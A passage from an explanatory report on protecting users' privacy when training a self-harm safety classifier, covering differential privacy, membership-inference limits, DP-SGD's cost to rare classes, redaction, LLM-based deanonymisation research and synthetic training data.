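The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one record". If it covers single messages at epsilon 0.5 and Ruth sent 20, using all her messages instead of none can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 22,000, which corresponds to epsilon 10. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect everything from one user. The developer can calculate the noise needed to protect a whole group of records,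 or change the training algorithm to limit each user's combined influence.

Both methods require grouping records by person. The training program can't do this in the stricter design for Ruth's messages, so the feature program would have to limit each account's records first.

### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on attacks. Suppose an attacker examines a finished classifier and decides whether Ruth's message was in its training data. Let *S* be the set of all classifiers that would lead the attacker to answer yes. If her message was in the data, the probability of a yes is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives the limit stated in *That which we call private* (2019):

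true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With delta near zero and a false-positive rate of 5%, an attack can recognise at most 13.6% of training records at epsilon 1 and 36.9% at epsilon 2. The 19% result of Hughes and colleagues would be impossible below an epsilon of about 1.33.

At epsilon 3, this formula allows a true-positive rate above 100%, so it no longer limits anything. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives another limit, which Jayaraman and colleagues include in their version:

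true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false-positive rate)

The table uses whichever limit is lower. Its last two columns show how confident an attacker could become that the record was in the training data, after initially putting the chance at 50% or 1%. These columns follow from a result in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) that, when delta is zero, the evidence can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε.

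| Epsilon | Highest true-positive rate at 5% false positives | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

Ruth's former partner might start out 1% confident. With epsilon 1, he could not get past 2.7%, however good his attack. With epsilon 8, the guarantee would allow him to become almost certain. Some deployed systems use even larger values. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists an Apple system for learning new words that uses epsilon 16 for each day of a user's data, which corresponds to a factor of nearly nine million.

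An attack can fail even when epsilon is large. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of records but not which half of them the developer used. It proves that some procedures give this attacker at most a two-thirds chance of guessing correctly whether a record was used, even though they don't satisfy DP at any finite epsilon. Real attackers are often closer to this one than to someone who knows every other record. A classifier trained at epsilon 8 may therefore resist the attacks people try, but developers have to test attacks to find out, because the guarantee at that epsilon rules out almost nothing.

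### How DP training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes how a training program uses gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. Training with DP-SGD repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
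2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by shrinking it to a maximum length *C* if it is longer. If *C* is 1 and Ruth's gradient has length 12, the program divides all its numbers by 12. It leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
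5. Divide by the expected batch size *B* and use the result to adjust the weights.
6. Update the running total of the privacy loss, and stop when it reaches the chosen limit.

Steps 3 to 5 calculate

g = (1/B) × [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

where gᵢ is the gradient of example *i* and N(0, σ²C²I) is the noise. Clipping ensures that Ruth's message can change the total by at most *C*, so the developer knows how much noise is needed to obscure it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a variant that divides by the actual batch size. There, her message changes the divisor as well as the total, so the privacy calculation has to account for both.

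Random batches also help, because most steps don't use her message. In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on 20,000 recordings for 12,500 steps, with about 32 recordings per batch, so each recording appeared in about 20 batches. With delta at 0.00001, a noise multiplier of 0.5 gave an epsilon of 4.98, and doubling the multiplier to 1 reduced epsilon to 0.50. Adding up a separate epsilon for every step would give a much larger total, so developers use more precise accounting methods.

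Computing a separate gradient for each example can be slow. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an image classifier, 30 passes through the data took eight hours without DP and about four days with it. Newer software processes many examples in parallel, but DP training still works best with very large batches, which reduce the noise per example.

### Why rare cases suffer most

DP-SGD has the most trouble learning patterns that few records share. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this by training classifiers on images of handwritten digits, with and without the two changes that DP-SGD makes. They kept about 6,000 training images of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8.

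| Training method | Accuracy on the rare digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (epsilon 6.23) | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, a common one, fell only from 99% to 98%. With just 50 images of the digit 8, the classifier couldn't learn to recognize it at any epsilon below 10.

A batch of 256 images contained about 28 of each common digit but only two or three 8s. The classifier was still getting the 8s wrong, so their gradients were longer, which could make up for their small number without clipping. During DP training, the average gradient for the 8s reached a length of 170, but clipping cut each 8's gradient to a length of 1. The noise was the same size for every digit. Over many steps, the noise partly cancelled out while the gradients of the common digits added up, but the contribution from the 8s was too small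 to overcome the noise.

Some of this loss is unavoidable under any DP method. The Ash user described earlier wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours. If a classifier trained without that user's records would learn to flag the code in 1% of training runs, and DP protects all of one user's records at epsilon 1, adding the records can raise that figure only to about 2.7%. The classifier can't learn a pattern from one person while hiding whether that person was in the data. If five people used the same code, the limit would rise above 99%. The definition of DP therefore prevents learning only when very few people share a pattern, and the loss on 500 images of the digit 8 comes from DP-SGD instead.

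DP tends to reduce accuracy most on the records that most need protection. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted test records in a set of coloured digits and measured how much the trained model revealed about them. The measured epsilon was 1.145 for a record from a minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group. A defence that removed easily memorised records removed a larger share of the minority groups' records and reduced accuracy on those groups.

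Overall accuracy can hide how much differential privacy damages a classifier. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to sort voice recordings into three unevenly sized groups. At epsilon 0.50, it put 93% of recordings into a single group, and at epsilon 0.12 it put all of them there. If 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, a self-harm classifier that failed in this way would flag nothing and still classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

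Even the AUC can stay almost the same when a DP classifier's precision falls. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports that DP changed the AUC of a model that predicted patients' deaths only from 0.898 to 0.896. But its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 22.1% to 13.9%. Part of that drop came from a change in the alert threshold, which also raised recall from 44% to 67%. The area under the precision-recall curve also fell, from 0.255 to 0.215, and that measure doesn't depend on a single threshold. A provider should therefore check precision and recall for each rare category before adopting a DP classifier.

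Differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but it doesn't always. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that accuracy on digits fell by 7 percentage points for common classes and 68 for the rare one, but found no consistent penalty for minorities on two other datasets. The loss depends on how hard a group's examples are as well as how many there are. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, prove that clipping and noise together make it harder for a simple type of neural network to memorise unusual examples, which it needs to do to recognise similar ones later.

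The usual remedies for scarce examples are harder to use with DP. Copying each self-harm record four times gives it up to four times the influence, so the provider has to count all four copies when it calculates epsilon. Changing the training algorithm may help a little. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, 2025) reports that a different DP algorithm raised accuracy on the rarest classes by about 5% to 8%, though only as measured on the training data. Collecting real examples from more people is the most dependable remedy, but it is also the hardest one for self-harm.

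### What recent DP models achieve

DP can work well for text classifiers when the task is simple and training starts from a pretrained language model. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two older language models on only 1,024 records, with protection for single records and a delta of 0.00001. Noise does more damage when training changes more weights, so the method trains only the layers that tolerate noise best. The table shows its accuracy.

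| Task | RoBERTa-Large, ε = 1 | RoBERTa-Large, ε = 10 | OPT-350M, ε = 1 | OPT-350M, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 94.2% | 94.4% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 78.6% | 79.4% | 64.5% | 76.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 77.0% | 80.3% | 40.2% | 59.0% |
| Which of five grades of sentiment does a review express? | 48.3% | 51.6% | 47.8% | 50.8% |

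RoBERTa-Large lost almost no accuracy under strong privacy on the easiest task. On the sentence task at epsilon 1, OPT-350M scored only slightly above the one-third expected from guessing. The starting model affected accuracy more than the DP method did. On the same task at epsilon 5, one method reached 59.8% with a small version of RoBERTa and 79.7% with the large one, while the methods Sha and colleagues compared on the large version ranged from 73.7% to 80.5%.

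These results are encouraging for a classifier that detects blunt threats. They are less informative about detecting indirect signs of distress, which is more like distinguishing five grades of sentiment, and none of the four tasks has a category as rare as self-harm. Five-way sentiment classification is also hard without DP, so privacy doesn't explain all of the low scores.

In a more ambitious test, Google trained a language model with a billion parameters from scratch under DP (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training used 2,048 chips and batches of about 518,000 sequences. The table compares the model with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without DP, and with the larger GPT-2 from 2019.

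| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | — |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Plausible endings for a description (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scored 3 points lower than Gemma 3 on questions about social situations and more than 28 points lower on trivia, where each answer may appear in few training texts. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Differential privacy doesn't account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used an older training recipe.

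In return, the model showed no sign of memorising its training text. Google's researchers took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. The guarantee is weaker for repeated text, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The epsilon for a sequence that appeared seven times could be as high as 14.

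Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that DP training may teach a model little about new subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model whose training data ended in 2020, on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about later AI products and related topics. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked its claims against Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but after DP fine-tuning at epsilon 8 it was 31.6%, so the model had learned nothing measurable.

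They also tried to teach GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At epsilon 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, and at epsilon 13 or below it learned none. The facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, and DP works better with more data. Recalling an exact fact is also harder than recognising a type of message, so a classifier would probably need fewer repetitions.

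DP fine-tuning protects only the records used for fine-tuning. If a provider had already used Ruth's messages to train the underlying language model without DP, that model could still reveal them.

### Urania trades rare topics for privacy

DP can also protect summaries of chatbot use. *Urania* describes a system that follows Clio's general approach but adds noise wherever information from the conversations could reach the published result:

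1. A language model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model converts the summary into numbers.
2. A DP version of k-means chooses the centres of the groups, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and discards groups that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
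5. A language model writes the group's summary from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

Clio relies on language models to leave out private details. Urania's guarantee would hold even if its models failed to follow their instructions, because its last step uses only a result that is already private.

The researchers ran the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. A language model then judged which system's summaries were better. The epsilons below include the amounts used for group sizes and for choosing the keyword list.

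| Total epsilon | Topics covered | Judgments that favoured Urania |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | — |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

The settings that preserved most topics guarantee very little privacy, since an epsilon of 17 corresponds to a factor of 24 million. At the strictest setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The judge's preference for Urania is poor evidence of quality, because the same kind of judge gave both systems an average score below 1.4 out of 5. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

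The researchers couldn't tell which topics disappeared. A safety team has reason to worry that the rare ones did, since the system discards small groups by design. If a few dozen people began using a new phrase for self-harm, Urania might remove that group even though the team would want to see it. A larger collection would help, because the noise stays the same size as the groups grow.

Urania's developers also tested an attack that tries to detect from the summaries whether one health conversation was among 100. The attack had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania at epsilon 21 and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the test mostly shows that this attack was weak. The guarantee covers single conversations, and the developers leave protection for all of a user's conversations to future work.

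### What DP does not protect

DP-SGD needs each record, or its features, to compute a gradient, so it doesn't stop the training system from reading Ruth's message or an engineer with access to that system from copying it. A presentation of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that DP doesn't stop hackers from reading or copying records either, and doesn't necessarily protect stored data. A provider still needs encryption, access controls and a TEE to protect the records during training.

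One form of DP, local DP, does hide individual records from the company that collects them. Apple uses it for its new-word system, in which each phone adds noise to its data before sending it. Apple can still learn what many people have in common, because the noise partly cancels out across millions of phones. But enough noise to disguise a whole message would leave little for a classifier to learn from.

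DP training also doesn't protect new messages that people send to the finished model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP at epsilons of 2, 4 and 8, then recorded its activations on 1,500 texts that were not in the training data. At each epsilon, an attacker could match all of the activations to the right texts. A provider that stores activations from a DP model therefore has to protect them as carefully as those from any other model.

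DP also doesn't hide facts that are true of a whole group. Suppose a classifier learns from thousands of people that messages about night shifts and hiding things from colleagues often accompany self-harm. Ruth's employer could run her work emails through it and conclude that she is at risk. DP wouldn't prevent this, because the classifier would have learned the same pattern without her message. Adding enough noise to prevent it would also make the classifier worse at recognising people who need help.

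## Can synthetic or rewritten records replace the originals?

Synthetic or rewritten records can replace most of the originals in a training set, though this usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate, and the provider still needs real records to test it. A provider that doesn't want to train on Ruth's message itself could mask the details that identify her, have a language model rewrite the message, generate new messages that resemble its whole collection, or have a model invent examples from a written policy.

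| Method | What the classifier trains on | What protects Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting identifiers | Her message with names and numbers masked | No guarantee: the filter may miss an identifier, and the rest may still identify her |
| Rewriting each record | A new version of her message | No guarantee: protection depends on what the model changes |
| Generating with DP | New messages modelled on the whole collection | A limit, set by epsilon, on how much her message can affect the output |
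| Generating from a policy | Invented messages | Her message plays no part, unless the generating model had already trained on it |

The first three methods need a program that reads her message, so the provider would still want to run that program inside a TEE. The provider would also have to change the output gate, which discards free text.

### Redaction with Privacy Filter

Redaction replaces identifiers with placeholders. OpenAI (2025) says it masks personal information before training its models and separates ChatGPT conversations from users' accounts before using them. In April 2026 the company released a redaction model called Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on a laptop. It assigns each token to one of eight categories or to none. The categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets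 such as passwords.

OpenAI (2026) reports in its model card that the filter found 98.0% of the personal information in PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark, and that 94.0% of what it masked was personal information. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.960. It rose to 0.974 after the company corrected errors in the benchmark's labels.

The filter misses more personal details when the text gives fewer clues. In another of OpenAI's tests, it found 86% of personal details when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, but 58% without one. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. Ruth mentions Harrow Lane without saying what it is, so the filter might well leave it in.

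Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 benchmarks. Its F1 score was 0.855 on one general collection but only 0.464 on synthetic medical consultations. Much of that drop came from excess masking. The filter found 82% of the medical identifiers, but only 32% of what it masked was labeled as an identifier, partly because the benchmark labels only details about the person asking the question. Excess masking removes some context the classifier could use, while the missed 18% could expose someone. OpenAI raised the filter's F1 score on medical and legal text from 0.545 to 0.962 by fine-tuning it on a tenth of the training examples from the same source, so a provider should adapt the filter to its own traffic.

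A filter with high recall can also fail often on long documents. If it catches 98% of names and a file contains 20 names, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, if its errors are independent. On real criminal case files, Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, according to *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). OpenAI warns users not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

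### Identifying people from what remains

Even if redaction removes every identifier, language models can now search the web for someone who fits the remaining details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per person.

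People who link their accounts aren't hiding, so most anonymous users would be harder to identify. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on interviews in which scientists had told Anthropic how they used AI. Anthropic had partly redacted the interviews before publishing them. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but couldn't fully verify them.

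*AgentDoxx* (2026) measured how much different kinds of editing help prevent identification. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each subject was. They then tested defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one attacking model had already identified. The table gives the average across 12 attackers.

| Editing | Characters changed | Subjects identified |
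|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that attackers tend to use | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3% of the subjects. A role, a project and a time span were often enough without a name. Wen and Li trained a small model to choose passages for removal, using records of earlier attacks that included the attackers' searches. Inserting false facts worked about as well as removal and took fewer changes, although some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors.

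All these people had public profiles and talked at length about their work. A single message of 82 characters gives an attacker much less to search for. The risk to Ruth would be greater if the provider kept many of her messages together, as it would have to for a classifier that detects worsening distress.

### Rewriting each record

A rewritten record can keep what a classifier needs while changing facts that could identify the writer. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) instruct a language model to rewrite each record so that it meets a condition, such as containing no private details, while changing as little else as possible. Ruth's message might become "I've started hurting myself again. Nobody I work with knows." The new version still shows that the self-harm is current and that she is hiding it.

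In their main anonymisation test, the researchers inserted invented personal details of 108 kinds into more than 20,000 sentences. Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the details with 80% precision, while a commercial detection service removed 53% with 52% precision. The test somewhat favoured Gemini, because it had also written the surrounding sentences. Most of the details were numbers in a fixed format, such as driving licence numbers, and removing those doesn't prevent the searches that Lermen and colleagues describe.

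A second experiment tested whether rewritten data was still useful. The researchers generated descriptions of 10,000 fictional companies, each with a current chief executive whose name was public and an incoming one whose name was secret. They trained small Gemini models on three versions of the data, then asked the models for the names of both executives.

| Training data | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
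|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detection service removed every name it found, including the public ones the model was supposed to learn. Rewriting kept most of the useful information because the rewriting model could identify from context which names were secret.

The researchers also used rewriting to remove toxic language from 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board. The average automated toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. A model trained on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, while conversations that Gemini generated from scratch shared about three times as many word pairs with one another.

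Detoxifying most safety data would remove the content a classifier needs to learn from. A hate-speech classifier, for example, has to learn from hateful messages, so a safety team would use only the anonymising instruction on them. The team could still use detoxified copies as harmless examples on the same subject, which would help the classifier learn that the subject alone is not a violation.

Rewriting every record takes a lot of computing, in the worst case about a third of what it takes to train a model on the same data. Using a smaller model can reduce this. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, Gemini Flash 8B did better than Pro 1.5 on the anonymisation test. The more serious weakness is that nobody can calculate how much a rewritten record still reveals. Someone might infer private facts by combining clues, a problem Jiang and colleagues leave to future work. Ruth's former partner,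 who saw the original, might also recognise the new version.

### Google's method for generating private text

A generator trained with DP produces messages that correspond to no particular original. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, describe how Google does this:

1. Start with a language model trained on public text.
2. Fine-tune a small set of its weights on the sensitive records with DP-SGD, the training method that clips each record's influence and adds noise.
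3. Generate new texts from the fine-tuned model.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on those texts.
5. Test the classifier on real records kept aside for the purpose.

Only the second step needs differential privacy, because later processing cannot weaken the guarantee. The provider can therefore generate a hundred texts or a million at the same epsilon.

Training fewer weights in the second step greatly reduces the noise. DP-SGD adds noise of the same size to every weight it trains, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's experiments used LaMDA, a model with about 8 billion weights that is now several generations old. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, needed only about 20 million, one four-hundredth as many. At the same clipping length, this makes the noise one-twentieth as long.

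Training too few weights also hurts, because the model can't learn much from the records. The researchers compared LoRA with training the whole model and with a method that trains only about 41,000 weights. They used public film reviews, business reviews and news articles as stand-ins for sensitive data. On the business reviews, LoRA produced the best training data for classifiers.

In many cases, a classifier trained on the synthetic text was more accurate than one trained directly on the real text with DP. Kurakin and Ponomareva suggest that this is because the generator had already been trained on public text. If so, the advantage should be smaller for kinds of harm that rarely appear in public text.

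Google used the method to train a safety classifier that checks the output of a language model on mobile phones. The developers generated a private version of their unsafe content, then filtered, expanded and mixed the examples to improve the classifier. The announcement shows that the method is practical, but it doesn't include the epsilon or a comparison with a classifier trained on the original content, so readers can't tell how much the method reduces accuracy.

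DP and rewriting can each protect information that the other misses. Jiang and colleagues point out that DP doesn't hide a secret that appears in many records. If hundreds of a bank's employees mention a planned merger in their messages, a DP generator could reproduce it, because removing any one message would make little difference. A provider could have a model rewrite the messages to remove mentions of the merger, then train the DP generator on the rewritten messages.

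### Methods without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which companies rarely give for their best models. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) introduced Aug-PE, which only needs to send requests to a model. The model first writes a set of messages without seeing any real ones. A program inside the provider's system then matches each real message to the closest invented one, which gets a vote. The program adds noise to the vote totals, keeps the invented messages with the most votes, asks the model for variations on them, and repeats the process. Ruth's message never reaches the model and can affect only one vote in each round.

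*MAPLE* (2026) explains that the method works poorly when the first invented messages are unlike the real ones. It then needs more rounds, and each round adds to the privacy loss. One Ash user, for example, invented a private code of shapes and colours. Messages in that code would probably have no close match in the first set, so their votes would go to unrelated messages, and later variations would be unlikely to produce the code.

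In *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts*, Nagesh, Chen and colleagues (2025) extract key phrases from the records with DP and put those phrases in the prompts, so the model again never receives a record. The resulting text kept much of the originals' value for training classifiers. A provider could use either method with an outside company's model.

Other methods give the records to the model, so the provider has to run the model in a protected environment. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) puts real texts in the prompt and uses DP to choose each new token. Earlier versions of this technique could produce fewer than ten examples at a reasonable epsilon, while this one produced thousands. A newer method, EPSVec, computes the average difference between a model's activations on real texts and on texts the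 model wrote. It adds noise to this difference once, then uses the result to steer the model as it writes, so the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of texts generated. *DP-RFT* (2026) instead trains the generator by reinforcement learning with DP.

### Why ordinary synthetic text can leak

Without DP, a generator can reveal its training records even if it never repeats a sentence from them. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) gave each of a set of test records, called canaries, a 50% chance of being added to a dataset of film reviews or news articles. They fine-tuned a language model on that data and used it to generate new texts. An attacker who saw only these texts then tried to tell which canaries the model had trained on.

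The best attack counted word pairs. A generator trained on Ruth's message might write "Harrow Lane" or "night shift" slightly more often than similar generators not trained on it. One difference is weak evidence, but the attack combines the evidence from every pair in the message. For canaries taken from the same kind of text as the training data, its AUC was 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news articles, where guessing gives 0.5.

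Including a canary in the training data barely changed how much of its wording appeared in the synthetic text. In one experiment with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text if the canary had been in the training data, and 28.0 if it had not. For sequences of four words, the averages were 4.9 and 4.1. A provider that searched the synthetic text for copied sentences would therefore find almost nothing and might wrongly conclude that the text was safe to publish.

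These figures overstate the risk to most people, because the researchers put each chosen canary into the training data 12 or 16 times. An attacker with access to the model did much better, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99 on the same kinds of canary. Publishing only the synthetic text is therefore safer than publishing the model that generated it, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) targeted unusual real records that appeared only once. On three of four collections, a membership inference attack on text from an ordinary fine-tuned generator identified 34% to 61% of the training records, with at most 5% false positives. With differentially private fine-tuning, the attack never identified more than 18%, and its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.65.

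The large drop is convincing, but the remaining leakage is uncertain. At epsilon 0.5, the audit reports a recognition rate of 16%. The DP guarantee limits the rate to 8.2%, or to 13.6% if epsilon is doubled because the audit swaps one record for another. Part of the reported rate must therefore be chance. Each setting had only about 50 training records to recognise, and the researchers reported the best of 32 scoring methods after seeing the results.

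Sun and colleagues also found that DP protected unusual records less than random ones, and that about a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. The most exposed records varied by generator, so a provider can't fix this by removing odd-looking messages in advance. It would have to test each synthetic dataset before releasing it.

### Inventing examples from a policy

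A provider can avoid using private records by giving a language model a written policy and asking for examples that break it and examples that don't. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google image classifier trained on images generated this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) uses synthetic examples for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for people to write about, though mainly for refusals and jailbreaks.

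The approach is the quickest way to respond to a new harm, because the provider can generate examples as soon as someone describes it. A DP generator can't produce them until enough people have written about the harm.

The main weakness of generating examples from a written policy is that they cover only cases the policy's writers thought of or the model can produce. They may also differ in style from real messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* copies the style of stored prompts, and it generates harmful and harmless examples in pairs with the same style so that the classifier can't use style to tell them apart. But if the stored prompts come from private conversations, the method can no longer guarantee that the generator has no access to private messages. A provider could instead use public prompts or prompts from users who consented.

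### Comparing the classifiers

Synthetic examples work best when the generator has a few real ones to imitate. In *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), a small spam detector trained on 100 real messages scored 0.637. Adding 362 generated messages raised the score to 0.935, almost the same as the 0.944 it reached with 4,045 mostly real ones. If that result held for self-harm, the 600 consented messages in Ruth's example, supplemented with generated ones, might provide much of the benefit of a far larger collection.

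Spam detection is an easy case, though. When the study cut the real data for nine tasks, including spam detection, to about 100 examples each, only four tasks kept at least 97% of their full-data score. The largest losses were in finding biomedical terms, where only 3% of the generated examples passed the study's quality checks, and in distinguishing fine-grained categories of names, where 24% passed. On the other tasks, more than 60% passed. Recognising indirect signs of distress may be more like those two tasks than like spam detection.

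Mental-health classifiers also need real examples to learn what people count as a symptom. *SynSym* (2026) trained a model on synthetic text to recognise psychiatric symptoms, but found that synthetic text alone was not enough to match human labels on real posts, because the real collections used different labelling rules. The researchers then trained the model further on real social media posts.

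Generated examples can be too easy to classify. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that classifiers trained on real images recognised hand-picked synthetic images more reliably than real ones. Adding examples that a classifier already gets right does little to improve it.

Testing on synthetic data can hide these problems. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained an image classifier on correct labels for synthetic images and reversed labels for real ones. A developer who tested it only on synthetic images would not see that it fails on real ones. The real test set also has to contain enough cases of the harm. *Handling Extreme Class Imbalance* (2025) compared suicide-risk models trained on real and synthetic data, but its test included only one positive case. All three models trained on synthetic data found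 it, and so did two trained on real data. A single case provides almost no evidence about which kind of training data works better.

For rare patterns, the choice of method matters more than the amount of text. Redaction would keep the Ash user's code of shapes and colours, and rewriting might keep it if the model didn't translate it into plain words. A DP generator with a small epsilon would almost certainly lose it, because DP hides patterns that come from one person. A policy would include the code only if its writers already knew about it. A provider that wants both privacy and coverage could use DP text for common expressions of distress and ask for consent to use unusual cases.

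### Text that engineers can read

In Ruth's earlier example, the engineers received embeddings and labels. If the classifier kept flagging nurses who discussed their patients, the engineers could see that its scores were wrong but couldn't read the training messages that had caused the error. With synthetic text, they could search for messages about nursing, notice that the generator had labelled many of them as self-harm, and correct the labels or remove the messages.

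Synthetic text also lets developers experiment without adding to the privacy loss. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers can use DP synthetic text to tune a classifier, keep it indefinitely and share it with third parties. A provider that deletes Ruth's message after a month could still have people read and relabel the synthetic text years later to train a classifier for a new policy.

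An outside research group could check the labels too, without access to the provider's record store. The provider can't take text back once it is published, so before publishing it should check that the epsilon is small enough and covers all of a person's messages.

Reading synthetic text can't reveal every error. If the labelling model marked all jokes about self-harm as "safe", the generator would learn to write such jokes with that label, and an engineer reading them might notice the mistake. But if the generator left out such jokes because they were rare, the synthetic text would look fine, and the problem would appear only when someone tested the classifier on real messages.

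## When does the law allow such records to be used?

In the European Union, a provider needs a legal basis to train a safety classifier on people's messages. For messages about health it also needs a specific exemption, and in Ruth's case the clearest one is her explicit consent. Turning her message into an embedding doesn't remove these requirements, even if no person ever reads the original. End-to-end encrypted messages raise a further problem, because messaging services promise that nobody outside the conversation can learn anything from them. So does child sexual abuse material, because possessing it is a crime.

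The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, or information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so a provider first has to work out which of the things it keeps still count as personal data.

### When a feature is still personal data

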